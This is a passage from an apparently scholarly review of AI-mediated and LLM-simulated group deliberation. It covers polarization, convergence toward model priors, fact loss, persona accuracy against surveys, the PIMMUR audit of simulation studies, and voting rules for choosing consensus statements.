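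Telling people only that they are dealing with an AI accomplishes less. Vuk and colleagues labeled their bot as an AI for only some groups, and the label did not significantly change the number of arguments people raised. Such a label does not disclose the system's aims. Shared messages may offer more protection than private ones, because everyone can see what the facilitator tells the others and object to it. Participants in the job experiment also preferred shared messages, and some who received private ones complained that the AI gave each member different responses.

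The effects of persuasion fade. In the earlier study of conversational AI, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A group that votes at the end of its discussion therefore decides when the facilitator's influence is probably close to its peak. Asking members again a few weeks later, before the decision becomes final, would show how much of the change had lasted.

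## What language models do when they deliberate together

In simulated deliberation, language models take the place of people. These participants, called agents, are often all copies of the same model. Researchers can assign each agent's starting position, decide whose messages it reads, and record what it writes in every round.

These experiments have produced three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose two simulated groups rate the same proposal on a seven-point scale, one starting around 5 and the other around 3. The model prior is 6.

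| Outcome | Group that starts around 5 | Group that starts around 3 | Settings that have produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift toward the group's own lean | Moves up | Moves down | Agents hear mostly their own side, or a clear majority starts on one side |
| Drift toward the model prior | Moves up | Moves up | Copies of one model hear a mix of views, with no clear majority at the start |
| Loss of disagreement | Gathers at 5 | Gathers at 3 | Agents repeatedly read everyone's statements, or have to agree |

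The first two outcomes can be distinguished only in the group that starts at 3. They can also occur together, because members who all end at the model prior no longer disagree.

### Moral dilemmas in pairs and threes

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models judge moral dilemmas differently in groups. Six models first rated alone how acceptable an action was, from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a shared judgment. Afterward, each copy reflected privately and gave a final rating. In personal dilemmas, the action harms someone directly (for example, pushing one person to save five). In impersonal ones, the harm is less direct (for example, flipping a switch that kills one person to save many).

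All six models accepted more direct harm for the greater good in groups than alone. Impersonal dilemmas showed no significant change.

| Model | Shift in groups (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by | Shift in willingness to use harm as a means (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 3.35 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | −0.43 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 1.63 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 2.61 |
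| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (significant only in threes) | 1.8 | 1.67 |

Log-odds measure how much the odds of a rating above any given point increase, not how many points the rating moves. If Gemma 3 had an even chance of rating an action above 4 when alone, it would have an 84 percent chance in a group. For GPT-4.1, the chance in a group would be 64 percent.

This shift may not be group polarization. The estimates compare groups with the same model working alone, so they don't depend on which side of the midpoint the model started on. By Luskin and colleagues' formula, a move from 3 to 3.5 is moderation and a move from 5 to 5.5 is polarization, but both would add to these estimates. Keshmirian and colleagues didn't vary the agents' starting positions, so no group was assigned to start on the opposite side. All six models moved the same way, so something about the task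 may favor accepting the harm, much as deliberating on punitive damages favored larger awards in mock juries.

Groups also had six rounds to reconsider, so some of the shift might come from longer reasoning rather than discussion. This is less likely because the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3, which already work through a problem at length before they answer, shifted too. A better test would compare the groups with a lone model that reconsidered its answer six times.

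People also accept more harm for the greater good when they decide in groups. Suggested reasons include lower stress and a feeling of connection with other members, neither of which has an obvious counterpart in a language model. Keshmirian and colleagues compare their results with a human study by Rokosz and colleagues (2025), which separated three possible causes: more weight on consequences, less weight on moral rules, and less reluctance to act. Only the first explained the shift in people.

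The same method gave a roughly similar result when the researchers pooled all six models, but individual models differed. GPT-4.1 shifted only when the action broke a moral rule for a better outcome, while Llama 3.3 became more accepting even of some actions with worse outcomes. On a questionnaire about using harm as a means to a good end, five of the six models gave answers much more accepting of such harm (last column of the table). Discussion therefore seems to have weakened the rule against harming someone in most of the models, whereas people in groups seem to keep the rule and care more about results.

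These explanations are less certain than the shift itself. Several differences between models only just pass the usual statistical threshold, and the researchers made many comparisons. They also report that, taken together, the models became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but the separate estimates for five of the six models show the opposite.

### How disagreement disappears

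In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two copies of a small Llama model debate 362 topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One copy spoke as an evidence-driven analyst, the other spoke as a values-focused ethicist, and a neutral AI moderated. The debaters' final positions had an average similarity of 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, although they weren't instructed to agree.

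That figure is an average cosine similarity, not the share of debates that ended in agreement. Cosine similarity measures how closely the lists of numbers that represent two texts' meanings point in the same direction. Two texts that disagree can still score high because they share a subject and a vocabulary. In a debate about film critics that Reza describes as polarizing, the agents' similarity fell but still ended at 0.77. The average of 0.88 is therefore weak evidence that the agents came to agree.

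The instructions also affected the results. In a second experiment with a different model, both debaters had contrarian personas, and their final positions varied much more from debate to debate. A moderator told to build consensus brought them closer together.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, provide stronger evidence because they recorded whether each agent answered yes or no. They used 1,044 news topics and 710 everyday moral conflicts that had divided human judges. They split the facts of each case among several agents, assigned each a yes or a no, and let them talk for three rounds. The agents' answers became steadily more alike, and they disagreed much less than people do in real online discussions.

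Facts also dropped out of the discussion. Wan and colleagues counted a fact as key if leaving it out could change how someone judges the issue. After three rounds, 22 to 72 percent of the key facts no longer appeared in any agent's statement. The share depended on the model, the topics and whose statements each agent could read, and it was highest for GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 agents that wrote about the news for three rounds without reading one another dropped 19 percent of the key facts, compared with 68 percent when they could all read one another, so interaction seems to cause most of the loss. Measured losses for individual agents ranged from 61 to 85 percent, but those figures overstate the problem because an agent's score falls when it picks up facts from others as well as when it drops its own. An agent that kept all four of its facts and added four new ones would score only 50 percent.

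A fact missing from the last statement may still have influenced the discussion earlier. To test whether losing facts affected decisions, Wan and colleagues selected less controversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. Groups got 19 percent of them wrong. This test is somewhat unfair to groups, because the model had already got every case right and any inconsistency in its answers could only lower the score. The loss seems to make groups easier to mislead. When one agent in a GPT-4.1 group received false information, 59 percent of the final outputs repeated it, although the same model had recognized every falsehood when it read the full article.

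Because the pool of facts shrank in these simulations, new information is unlikely to explain why the agents converged.

The way messages circulate affects how much disagreement remains. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, had five GPT-4o-mini agents discuss 40 news cases under several procedures. In some, every agent repeatedly read a shared pool of contributions, while in another, agents passed statements along in a relay. The researchers scored from 0 to 1 how far the agents made the same claims and took the same view of them. In the simpler versions of these procedures, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.63 with pooling and fell from 0.36 to 0.29 in the relay. Pooling also steadily reduced the number of distinct claims. The relay kept more variety, but fewer of its claims reached the whole group.

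### The hidden-anchor model

The unstated position that pulls on each agent in Pokharel and Dantu's model is its hidden anchor. The opinion of agent i changes from one round to the next as follows:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + α × Σⱼ[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)] + βᵢ × [bᵢ − xᵢ(t)]

Here xᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i gives to an answer in round t, and the sum covers the agents j whose messages agent i reads. The number α sets how strongly agents move toward one another. The anchor bᵢ is a fixed position, and βᵢ sets how strongly agent i moves toward it. The equation reduces to averaging if βᵢ is 0, and it becomes a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model if bᵢ is the agent's own first answer.

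Suppose three agents all start at 0.60, with an anchor of 0.90 and a pull of 0.34. The agents have no differences to average out, so only the anchor moves them. Over five rounds they rise to 0.70, 0.77, 0.81, 0.84 and 0.86, which looks like group polarization. But agents that start at 0.30 would also rise, to 0.82, and agents that start at 0.95 would fall toward 0.90.

Pokharel and Dantu had three copies of a language model rank possible diseases for a list of symptoms. Over five more rounds, each copy revised its ranking after reading one other copy's answer. With Llama-3.1-70B, at least one copy's confidence in the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting level in 77 percent of runs. With Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, this happened in about a quarter of runs.

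The researchers also used the hidden-anchor model to predict runs they had left out of the fit, because an equation with more adjustable numbers will almost always fit old data better. For Llama, the model explained 44 percent of the variation in round-to-round changes, compared with about 5 percent for simple averaging. For Qwen3 it did no better, on average, than simple averaging, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. The estimated pull toward the anchors was about equally strong in all three language models, but Llama's anchors lay well outside the range of its starting answers, while those of the other two lay near it.

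The evidence for a distant anchor therefore comes mainly from one model, and what the anchor represents is unclear. Llama gave its starting answers before reading any others, so it moved away from what it said when asked alone. Pokharel and Dantu interpret the anchor as an internal belief, but they inferred it from the answers and did not measure it inside the model. A model that became more confident each time it reread its own answer would produce a similar curve. The anchor was also not a reliable guide to the truth, since Llama settled on the correct disease in 43 percent of runs, compared with 57 percent for each of the other models.

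Applying the equation to values is an inference. The experiment measured confidence in the correct diagnosis. On a question of values, the equation would have to describe how strongly an agent supports a position, and nobody has shown that it does.

Other experiments do suggest that models tend to favor particular answers to contested questions. Wan and colleagues asked each model directly for its answer and compared this with the majority view of the corresponding group. The two matched in 59 to 76 percent of cases, even though the researchers had assigned the agents different starting answers. If yes and no were equally common, the two would match by chance about half the time, so the models' own answers seem to influence the group's majority view but fall far short of determining it.

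Ohagi (2024), in *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, found a stronger shift in opinion. He had 100 agents discuss whether AI should have human rights, with 20 starting at each of five positions from "absolutely must give" to "absolutely must not give". In each round, every agent read the views of five others and updated its own. If the agents had averaged the views they read, the population would have moved to neutral. When agents were only slightly more likely to read views from their own side, all 100 GPT-3.5 agents ended mildly against, and 99 of 100 GPT-4 agents ended absolutely against.

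These models are from 2023, and later versions may have different priors. The prior can also depend on the language of the discussion. When GPT-3.5 agents discussed whether master's students should go on to a doctorate, they ended up mostly in favor in English and entirely neutral in Japanese.

A pull toward the model prior isn't always harmful. One of Reza's debates began with a racist claim about why American cities declined. The agents abandoned it almost entirely in the first round, probably because of the model's training rather than persuasion by the other agent. Few people would want a simulated group to polarize around that claim. But on a question where reasonable people disagree, the same pull would give the developer's training choices more influence than the agents' assigned views.

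### A like-minded group that did not polarize

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, simulated a version of Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment with French students. Four agents started at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so their mean was 1.5. They discussed a question until they agreed, and then each gave a rating. If the agents had behaved like the students, the mean should have risen.

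Over 24 runs with three models, the group's mean shifted by an average of −0.09 points, with a standard deviation of 0.56. If the runs were independent, the average shift in this setting probably lies between −0.33 and +0.15. A small polarizing effect is possible, but an average rise of half a point is unlikely. In 21 of the 24 runs, the group's mean ended between 1 and 2, as we would expect if the agents compromised.

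Liu and colleagues then tried to produce polarization by adding a sentence to every agent's profile:

- A preference for saying what one really thinks over settling in the middle made discussions two and a half times as long, but ratings stayed near the middle of the starting range.
- A tendency to be persuaded by unfamiliar arguments raised the shift by 0.19 points, too little to distinguish from chance.
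- A reluctance to hold up the group lowered it by 0.23 points. This was the only clear effect, and it went in the expected direction.

Copies of the same model probably have few new arguments to offer one another, so the persuasive-arguments account would predict little or no shift here. The researchers also assigned the starting ratings, so the difference between agents at 1 and 3 did not come from anything they had learned or experienced. Models trained on different data, or agents given different evidence, would better test whether arguments can polarize a simulated group.

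The result doesn't rule out a pull toward the model prior. All the groups started on the positive side, so a prior between 1 and 2 would have kept them there as well as compromise would. The wording of the profiles also mattered, since one version gave an average shift of −0.44 without any added sentence. A researcher who had used only that version might have concluded that simulated groups become more moderate.

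### Simulations that do polarize

Simulated agents polarize more readily when researchers control which other agents they hear from. Ohagi varied how strongly agents preferred to hear from others on their own side, especially those with more extreme views. His GPT-4 results on human rights for AI depended heavily on the setup.

| Starting positions | Preference for own side | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
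| 20 percent at each position | Weaker | 99 percent absolutely against |
| 20 percent at each position | Stronger | 55 percent absolutely against, 45 percent absolutely in favor |
| 60 percent mildly in favor, 10 percent at each other position | Weaker | All absolutely in favor |
| 60 percent mildly in favor, 10 percent at each other position | Stronger | Nearly 80 percent absolutely in favor, the rest absolutely against |

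In the first row, the population moved to the model prior. In the third, a population that leaned mildly in favor ended up unanimously holding the most extreme view in favor, against the direction of the prior. Of these simulations, this one most resembles group polarization in people. However, 10 percent of the agents held that view from the start, so the others could have been following them.

The second row shows a population splitting into two camps, and the rule for choosing whom to hear explains much of the split. For an agent at position s that is not neutral, the chance of hearing an agent at position r on the same side or the other depends on

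1 / (1 + e^(−a(r − s)))

where positive numbers stand for the agent's own side and a is the strength of the preference. Take an agent at 1 on a scale from −2 to 2, with equally many others at every position. With a = 1, it is almost three times as likely to hear an agent at 2 as a neutral one, and the average view it hears is about 1.05, slightly more extreme than its own. With a = 0.5, the average is 0.57. Under the stronger setting, a mild agent has almost nothing pulling it back toward the middle.

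Averaging still can't explain why both camps ended at the extremes. Under the stronger setting, an agent at 2 hears positions that average about 1.24, which should move it toward the center. Something in how GPT-4 updated its position must have pushed the agents the rest of the way to the extremes. With only 10 agents, an agent's five conversation partners couldn't all come from its own camp, and the groups always ended in agreement.

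In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) also controlled which agents heard each other. They placed 50 GPT-4o-mini agents in social networks and showed each agent only those neighbors whose views were within two points of its own on a scale from −2 to 2. After 30 simulated days, large clusters of similar views had formed in two kinds of network that resemble real ones, but not in a network with random links. Neighbors can come to hold similar views without those views becoming more extreme, so the clusters alone don't show polarization toward the extremes. Showing agents with extreme views an opposing opinion reduced the clustering, as did reminding them that issues are rarely black and white.

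Language model agents may come to disagree less even when they connect to like-minded agents. In *Agent-based Modeling*, Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents starting positions from real Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. In every round, each agent connected to the five others whose stated views were closest to its own starting position. Clusters of like-minded agents formed whether the agents were language models or followed a simple averaging formula. But the language models' views ended up much less spread out, with a variance of 0.26 on gun control and 0.35 on abortion, compared with 0.62 and 0.58 for the agents that used the formula.

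The researchers conclude that the language models converged largely by giving up their own positions. Part of the difference may come from how positions were measured. A program set the starting positions by scoring the original Reddit comments, but from the first round on it scored text written by a language model. If the model expresses a strong view more politely than a Reddit user does, the score would move toward the middle before any agent had influenced another. Ohagi similarly noticed that emotional reasons became calm and polite after a single round.

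Researchers can also produce division by telling agents how to treat opposing views. Pokharel and Dantu cite a 2024 simulation by Chuang and colleagues in which agents drifted toward an accurate consensus unless their prompts described confirmation bias, in which case they split into factions. Because the researchers prompted this behavior, the split doesn't show that discussion alone would divide the agents.

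When Ohagi told every agent that it was stubborn and always thought it was right, the final distribution of opinions was almost the same as the first. Wan and colleagues found that stubborn personas also preserved more of the disagreement in their groups, but these groups lost nearly as many facts as the others. Mixing models from different companies preserved more facts. After three rounds of discussion about the news, groups that combined GPT, Gemini and Qwen models still mentioned 60 percent of the key facts, compared with 36 percent for groups that combined three versions of GPT.

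## Whether simulated groups can stand in for people

When simulated agents give up their positions, that is a finding about how language models behave, whether or not people would do the same. Several proposals would use simulated discussion to replace human discussion or prepare for it, so they also require the agents to resemble people, though how closely depends on the proposal.

### Simulated panels, AI representatives and practice

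Jan Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, made the most ambitious of these proposals while he was an alignment researcher at OpenAI. He wanted a process that would bring society's values into decisions about chatbots that companies mostly make alone. His plan has four steps:

1. Collect questions of value that chatbots already face, such as how to answer someone who asks about abortion.
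2. Hire people with varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to help them find information, and record what they say and decide.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's upbringing, politics and moral convictions.
4. When a new question comes up, let copies of the model deliberate on it, each with a different background, and combine their conclusions.

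The case for using simulated panels is mostly their low cost and speed. Leike estimated that a fairly representative panel of real people costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, too much to run one on each of millions of questions. A cheap model of the time could simulate tens of hours of discussion for a dollar. He imagined a button next to each ChatGPT answer that would let a user object to it and start a simulated panel. Developers could also rerun a panel with different members to see how much its verdict depends on who takes part. He wanted people to keep making the important decisions, with simulated panels as an approximation for the rest.

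He also warned that models repeat stereotypes from their training text and that nobody would be clearly responsible for a bad decision. He thought it technically hard to simulate people who learn about a subject and change their minds. That difficulty matters most here, because if agents can only reproduce the opinions people start with, a survey would work just as well.

In *Habermolt*, each AI agent represents one living person, whom it interviews and keeps notes on. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and submits an opinion and a ranking of the proposed statements without consulting the user. Users can correct or withdraw anything later, and a weekly email points them to a recent action that may have misrepresented them. This lets people have a say in decisions they have no time to follow. By May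 2026, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations, or about 15 each. This use requires more accuracy about individuals than Leike's does, because a simulated panel could reach the right answer overall while getting some of its members wrong, but an agent that misjudges its user fails the one person it represents.

Simulated groups don't need to match people as closely when they are used for practice. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built a tool for learning to write policies that many people can accept. It draws on interviews with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should prefer domestic job applicants. A user drafts a policy, a language model predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it, and the user can listen to clips of the interviewees explaining their reasons. In a randomized trial with 44 students, those who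 could hear the reasons reported understanding other perspectives better, and wrote policies that acknowledged more viewpoints, than those who saw only the predicted support.

The model correctly predicted interviewees' previously reported stances 82 percent of the time. But the interviews had covered the same two issues, so the test mostly shows that a model can recognize a view someone has already explained. When a student rewrites the policy, the model has to predict stances on a text that no interviewee has seen. This limitation may not matter much for teaching, because a student who misjudges how many people would accept a policy has still practiced listening to objections. A developer who makes the same mistake may build it into a product.

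### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports a systematic audit of 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The auditors checked each study against six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each principle, counting only studies that gave enough information to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | All studies | Polarization and echo chambers | Group deliberation |
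|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | 85 | 85 | 91 |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures the researcher supplies | 93 | 100 | 81 |
| Memory | Agents retain what happened in earlier rounds | 84 | 95 | 80 |
| Minimal control | Instructions do not steer agents toward the expected behavior | 47 | 46 | 53 |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell what the experiment is about | 38 | 46 | 71 |
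| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people | 36 | 58 | 48 |

At least 91.1 percent of the studies broke one or more of the principles, and only 14 met all six. A study can break a principle without its result depending on that, so this doesn't mean that nine in ten results are wrong. The last row is the most troubling for anyone who wants to learn about people, because about half of the deliberation studies never checked their results against human data. Those studies can't show that people would do the same.

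To test unawareness, the auditors gave six current models the studies' instructions and asked what each experiment was about. The models were right in 65.2 percent of cases. Older models were right in 50.8 percent of cases in a pilot review of only 39 papers. A model that can identify an experiment when asked won't necessarily think of it while taking part, but some do. In one simulation of friendships and enmities, agents cited the relevant social theory by name while deciding how to treat one another.

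The figures for minimal control are rougher because they rely on judgments by language models, which agreed only moderately with human coders and tended to count an assigned personality as steering.

### The same simulations under stricter rules

The auditors also reran five published simulations after removing the features that broke the principles. The one closest to group polarization simulated the spread of fake news. Its agents were told that humans often show confirmation bias and that the agents should do the same. An average of 56 percent of agents believed the false story with that instruction, compared with 33 percent without it. The agents had been repeating the instruction in their reasoning, and after it was removed they more often asked for independent confirmation.

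Three other results also weakened or disappeared:

- In the simulation of friendships, the share of three-person groups that fitted the theory fell from 61 to 34 percent when agents had to work out who was friendly with whom from conversation instead of reading a list.
- Models changed their answers to follow a majority less often when they heard the others' views in a discussion than when the prompt stated how many had chosen each answer.
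- Messages passed along a chain of agents lost their meaning faster without an instruction to repeat them as accurately as possible.

The fifth result held up. In a growing social network, a few agents gained far more friends than the rest, even when newcomers had to choose friends by talking to other agents and could not see who was popular.

The auditors chose simulations that had broken the rule on steering or the one on unawareness, so these five are not a representative sample of the 576. The reruns show that the original results depended on their instructions, but they don't show which version is more like people. Real people do tend to accept evidence for their own side too easily, so an agent without the instruction may be a worse imitation of someone reading the news, even if it is a better test of what language models do unprompted.

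### Personas and survey answers

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison with people so far. The researchers gave 640 Korean personas eight two-choice policy questions from two national surveys. Their main model was GPT-6 Sol, and they repeated the tests with five others.

The personas' average views were far from those of the Korean population. On a question about work and family, all 640 personas took the same side, while real respondents split 61 to 39. On housing, 98 percent of personas took a side that 53 percent of respondents took. The average gap over the eight questions was 31 percentage points, whereas guessing an even split on every question would have given an average gap of 9.

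More detailed personas did not solve the problem. Without any persona, the model was off by 41 points. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced this to 30, and adding a full life story as well left it at 31. The personas also failed to capture which groups disagree. Where the survey showed one group favoring a position more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons, wrong in 51, and tied in the other 10. Results were similar for the other models and for American personas. Jang and colleagues cite earlier American research in which personas reproduced some overall survey results, so accuracy may vary with the questions and the country.

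The personas' views also varied too little. Two real respondents of the same sex, age, education and region gave the same pair of answers to an original survey question 4 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 percent for two personas matched the same way. A panel of such personas therefore starts deliberating with much less disagreement than a panel of real people would.

Something similar seems to happen to AI representatives with real users. In *Habermolt*, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average cosine similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who sit through an interview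 may already have more unusual views. Still, the comparison suggests that when an agent's notes don't cover a question, it relies on the model's prior. Asking the user about that question helps, but it takes up time that the representative was supposed to save.

### Whether agents change one another's minds

Even personas that matched a survey perfectly might respond to discussion differently from people. Jang and colleagues tested this by having six agents, three on each side of a question, discuss it for three rounds. Before the discussion and after each round, every agent privately chose a position. Between 35 and 50 percent of the agents changed sides, and on most questions the even split became a clear majority.

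Most of the movement that looked like persuasion seems to come from agents writing out arguments, whether or not they see anyone else's. In five of the six models, the rooms ended with almost the same average split when agents couldn't see each other's contributions as when they could. Simply asking the question again changed only 16 percent of GPT-6 Sol's answers and left the rooms close to even. The other agents did affect the results in particular rooms, mainly on the one question where the personas were divided, but their effect largely disappeared in the averages.

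Liu and colleagues found the same problem in a game where agents could contribute to a shared fund. Agents told to do what those around them were doing contributed more. This increase was already there in the first round, before any agent had seen what the others gave, so it is not evidence that generosity was spreading.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the agents were showing group polarization or a pull toward the model's prior. They started some rooms with all six agents on one side and others with all six on the opposite side. On six of seven questions, both kinds of room ended close to where the evenly split rooms did, sometimes with a majority for a position nobody had held at the start. Like-minded people would normally have stayed on their own side. The population's survey result usually lay outside the range of these end points.

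Agents in all six models were also far less likely to change sides when the prompt included a one-line reminder of their starting position. An organizer could therefore make a simulated public look open-minded or stubborn without meaning to, and reading the transcripts would not reveal it. Other language models, acting as judges, rated rooms where nobody changed sides about as highly as rooms where many did, and the agents replied to one another more with every round.

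Jang and colleagues compared simulated opinion change with real change in a 2017 South Korean Deliberative Poll about two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They built agents from 498 real people's answers to the first survey and put them through the same discussion procedure. The agents did not match the real panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed, and gave arguments less weight when they came from other participants.

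This comparison with a real panel's decisions is the kind of check that Leike considered closest to what matters. It doesn't test his full proposal, because he wanted to train models on recorded deliberation, and Jang and colleagues only gave ordinary models a description to follow. *Habermolt* cites a 2025 study by Jarrett and colleagues that trained models, with some success, to represent particular people in the search for a consensus. Such training might fix part of the mismatch. To find out, researchers would have to test the trained agents on discussions they had not learned from, and on questions where people changed their minds. In the Deliberative Polls that Luskin and colleagues analyzed, groups' average shift toward or away from the midpoint was close to zero, so a simulation that always predicted no movement would have looked accurate on average.

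Simulated groups can differ from people in games as well as in discussions. In a well-known experiment, people kept contributing to a shared fund if they could punish those who gave little. When Liu and colleagues simulated it, contributions became less frequent over time despite the punishments. About half of the punishments fell on agents that had given at least the average amount, and agents that had just been punished gave no more often than the others.

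### A hypothesis to test on people

Simulations can suggest good experiments even if they are inaccurate. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, ran 50,000 simulated group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models played the people, who exchanged views for seven rounds in groups with either similar or mixed members. In some discussions they also consulted an AI, which agreed with them, disagreed or stayed neutral. An AI that took a side had more influence if it knew the person's profile. A neutral AI had considerably more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed ones, arguably because similar people otherwise only reinforce one another's views.

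If this were true of people, it would be useful to know, since like-minded groups are the most likely to drift. Grisold and Schneider rightly present it as a hypothesis. In every round with the AI, each simulated person received one opinion from another simulated person and one from the AI, so the AI supplied half of what each heard. People may also give text from an AI less weight than one language model gives to text from another. Running more simulated discussions would not settle whether the result applies to people. In Liu and colleagues' version of the French polarization experiment, 24 runs gave a standard error of 0.11 points, and 2,400 equally variable runs would reduce it to 0.01. The extra runs would measure more precisely where the models end up, but would not reduce the difference between the models and people.

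A test with people would need to compare like-minded and mixed groups, each with and without a neutral AI, and measure private opinions before and after. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example for AI facilitators, detecting an effect 0.4 standard deviations larger in like-minded groups would take 94 groups of four in each of the four conditions. That is about 1,500 people, a few hundred more than Revel recruited.

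### What a simulated consensus is evidence of

A simulated consensus is direct evidence of where a particular model ends up, given certain instructions and starting positions. It can also show that a procedure is fragile. If replacing two personas reverses the verdict, the verdict is a poor basis for a rule. A stable verdict is harder to interpret. Leike suggested testing robustness by rerunning panels with different members, but a model that ignored its personas and always gave its default answer would pass that test.

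Simulated discussions can also be used to find arguments, as Jang and colleagues recommend. In their debates, the agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Researchers should collect arguments from every round, because groups of agents tend to drop facts as they converge. An argument from a persona can be worth considering even if no real person with that background would make it, as long as nobody counts it as a vote.

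People might not reach the same agreement as simulated groups, and an error in either direction could mislead the user. Suppose a developer tests an AI mediator on simulated like-minded groups, and they settle calmly near the middle, but would have done so with any mediator or none. The developer might wrongly conclude that the mediator needs no protection against polarization. Real groups from one party or one church could then drift further from the rest of the public, and the developer would have no reason to check. The simulation could also mislead the developer about the issue under discussion, because a rule that looks uncontroversial among the agents may face strong opposition from people whose views the personas never expressed.

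Simulations that make people look more extreme than they are lead to other mistakes. If a simulation drifts toward the model prior, its user may mistake an extreme position for what people would think after careful reflection. Some simulated groups accepted more direct harm for the greater good, for example, and a developer could read that shift as public permission. Or the user might decide that people can't be trusted to discuss the subject and cancel a real consultation that would have gone well.

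The same result can contain both errors. The simulation showed 98 percent in favor on housing when the real figure was 53, so its average was much too far to one side and it left out nearly all of the opposition.

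## Voting rules and reports that keep disagreement visible

Any group that produces a joint statement, whether its members are people or simulated agents, needs a rule for choosing the text. The rule determines how far a majority has to compromise, and readers who see only the winning statement can't tell whether another rule would have chosen a different one.

### Two statements and four rules

Suppose three members of a group favor a proposal and two oppose it. All five rate two draft statements from 1 to 7. Statement A argues for the proposal without reservations, and the members rate it 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2. Statement B is a compromise, which they rate 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4.

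| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average rating | 5.0 | 4.6 | A |
| Pairwise majority vote | 3 votes | 2 votes | A |
| Highest product of ratings | 1,372 | 2,000 | B |
| Highest rating from the least satisfied member | 2 | 4 | B |

Every supporter prefers A by two points and every opponent prefers B by two points, so the larger side's preferred text has the higher average rating. Majority voting favors the larger side even more because it ignores how strongly people feel. If the ratings were 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1 for A and 5, 5, 5, 7 and 7 for B, A would still win a majority vote, but B would have a much higher average. Choosing a one-sided text like A can produce a choice shift.

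Careless or exaggerated ratings can change the result under rules that restrain the majority. If one supporter carelessly rated B at 1, the rule that protects the least satisfied member would switch to A. Averages reward exaggeration. If the two opponents each rated A one point lower and B one point higher, B would win by 5.0 to 4.6. Tessler and colleagues point out this weakness of ratings, and also question weighing the strength of one person's preference directly against another's. Designers still use averages. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a mediator drafts several summaries of the positions of simulated lawmakers and keeps the one with the highest average rating.

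### What happened when researchers changed the rule

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tested such rules with people in the United Kingdom. Their system was a predecessor of the Habermas Machine and likewise chose among 16 drafts by predicting members' reactions. It combined the predictions with the formula

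W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

where uᵢ is member i's predicted agreement and α sets how much the rule dislikes inequality. With α = 0 the formula gives the average. As α approaches 1 it ranks statements by the product of the ratings, and as α grows without limit it considers only the least satisfied member. In the example above, the choice switches from A to B when α is between 0.5 and 0.6.

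The researchers tested all three versions in an experiment and found no reliable difference in how people rated the chosen statements. In the only comparison distinguishable from chance, the averaging rule did better for the least satisfied member than the rule designed to protect that member.

One of their examples suggests why. Three people in a group of four opposed a ban on smoking in the home, and one wanted it. Using the averaging rule, the system chose a statement that supported a ban in public places but not in homes, and the members rated it 5, 7, 3 and 7. A draft made without the selection step supported a ban in homes with children. The members rated it lower, at 4, 6, 2 and 4, although it sounds more like a compromise. The first statement was better both on average and for the dissenter, so either rule would have selected it. Bakker and colleagues think this happened more generally.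 The 16 drafts may also have been too similar, or the predictions too rough, for the rule to matter. The null result therefore doesn't show that rules are unimportant when a group faces a choice like the one between A and B.

The statements depended on whose opinions went into them. When the system silently left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the result 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale than the others did, though they rated its quality about the same. On questions that divided a group, everyone in the group agreed with at least one of the system's statements 41 percent of the time. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous when it isn't.

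Another approach is to pursue fairness while writing a statement instead of choosing among finished drafts. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes algorithms that search for a wording acceptable to the least satisfied member. The main test used opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments, but a language model estimated how well each statement matched each person's opinion. It is therefore unclear whether the people themselves would have been more satisfied.

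### A minority's right to block a statement

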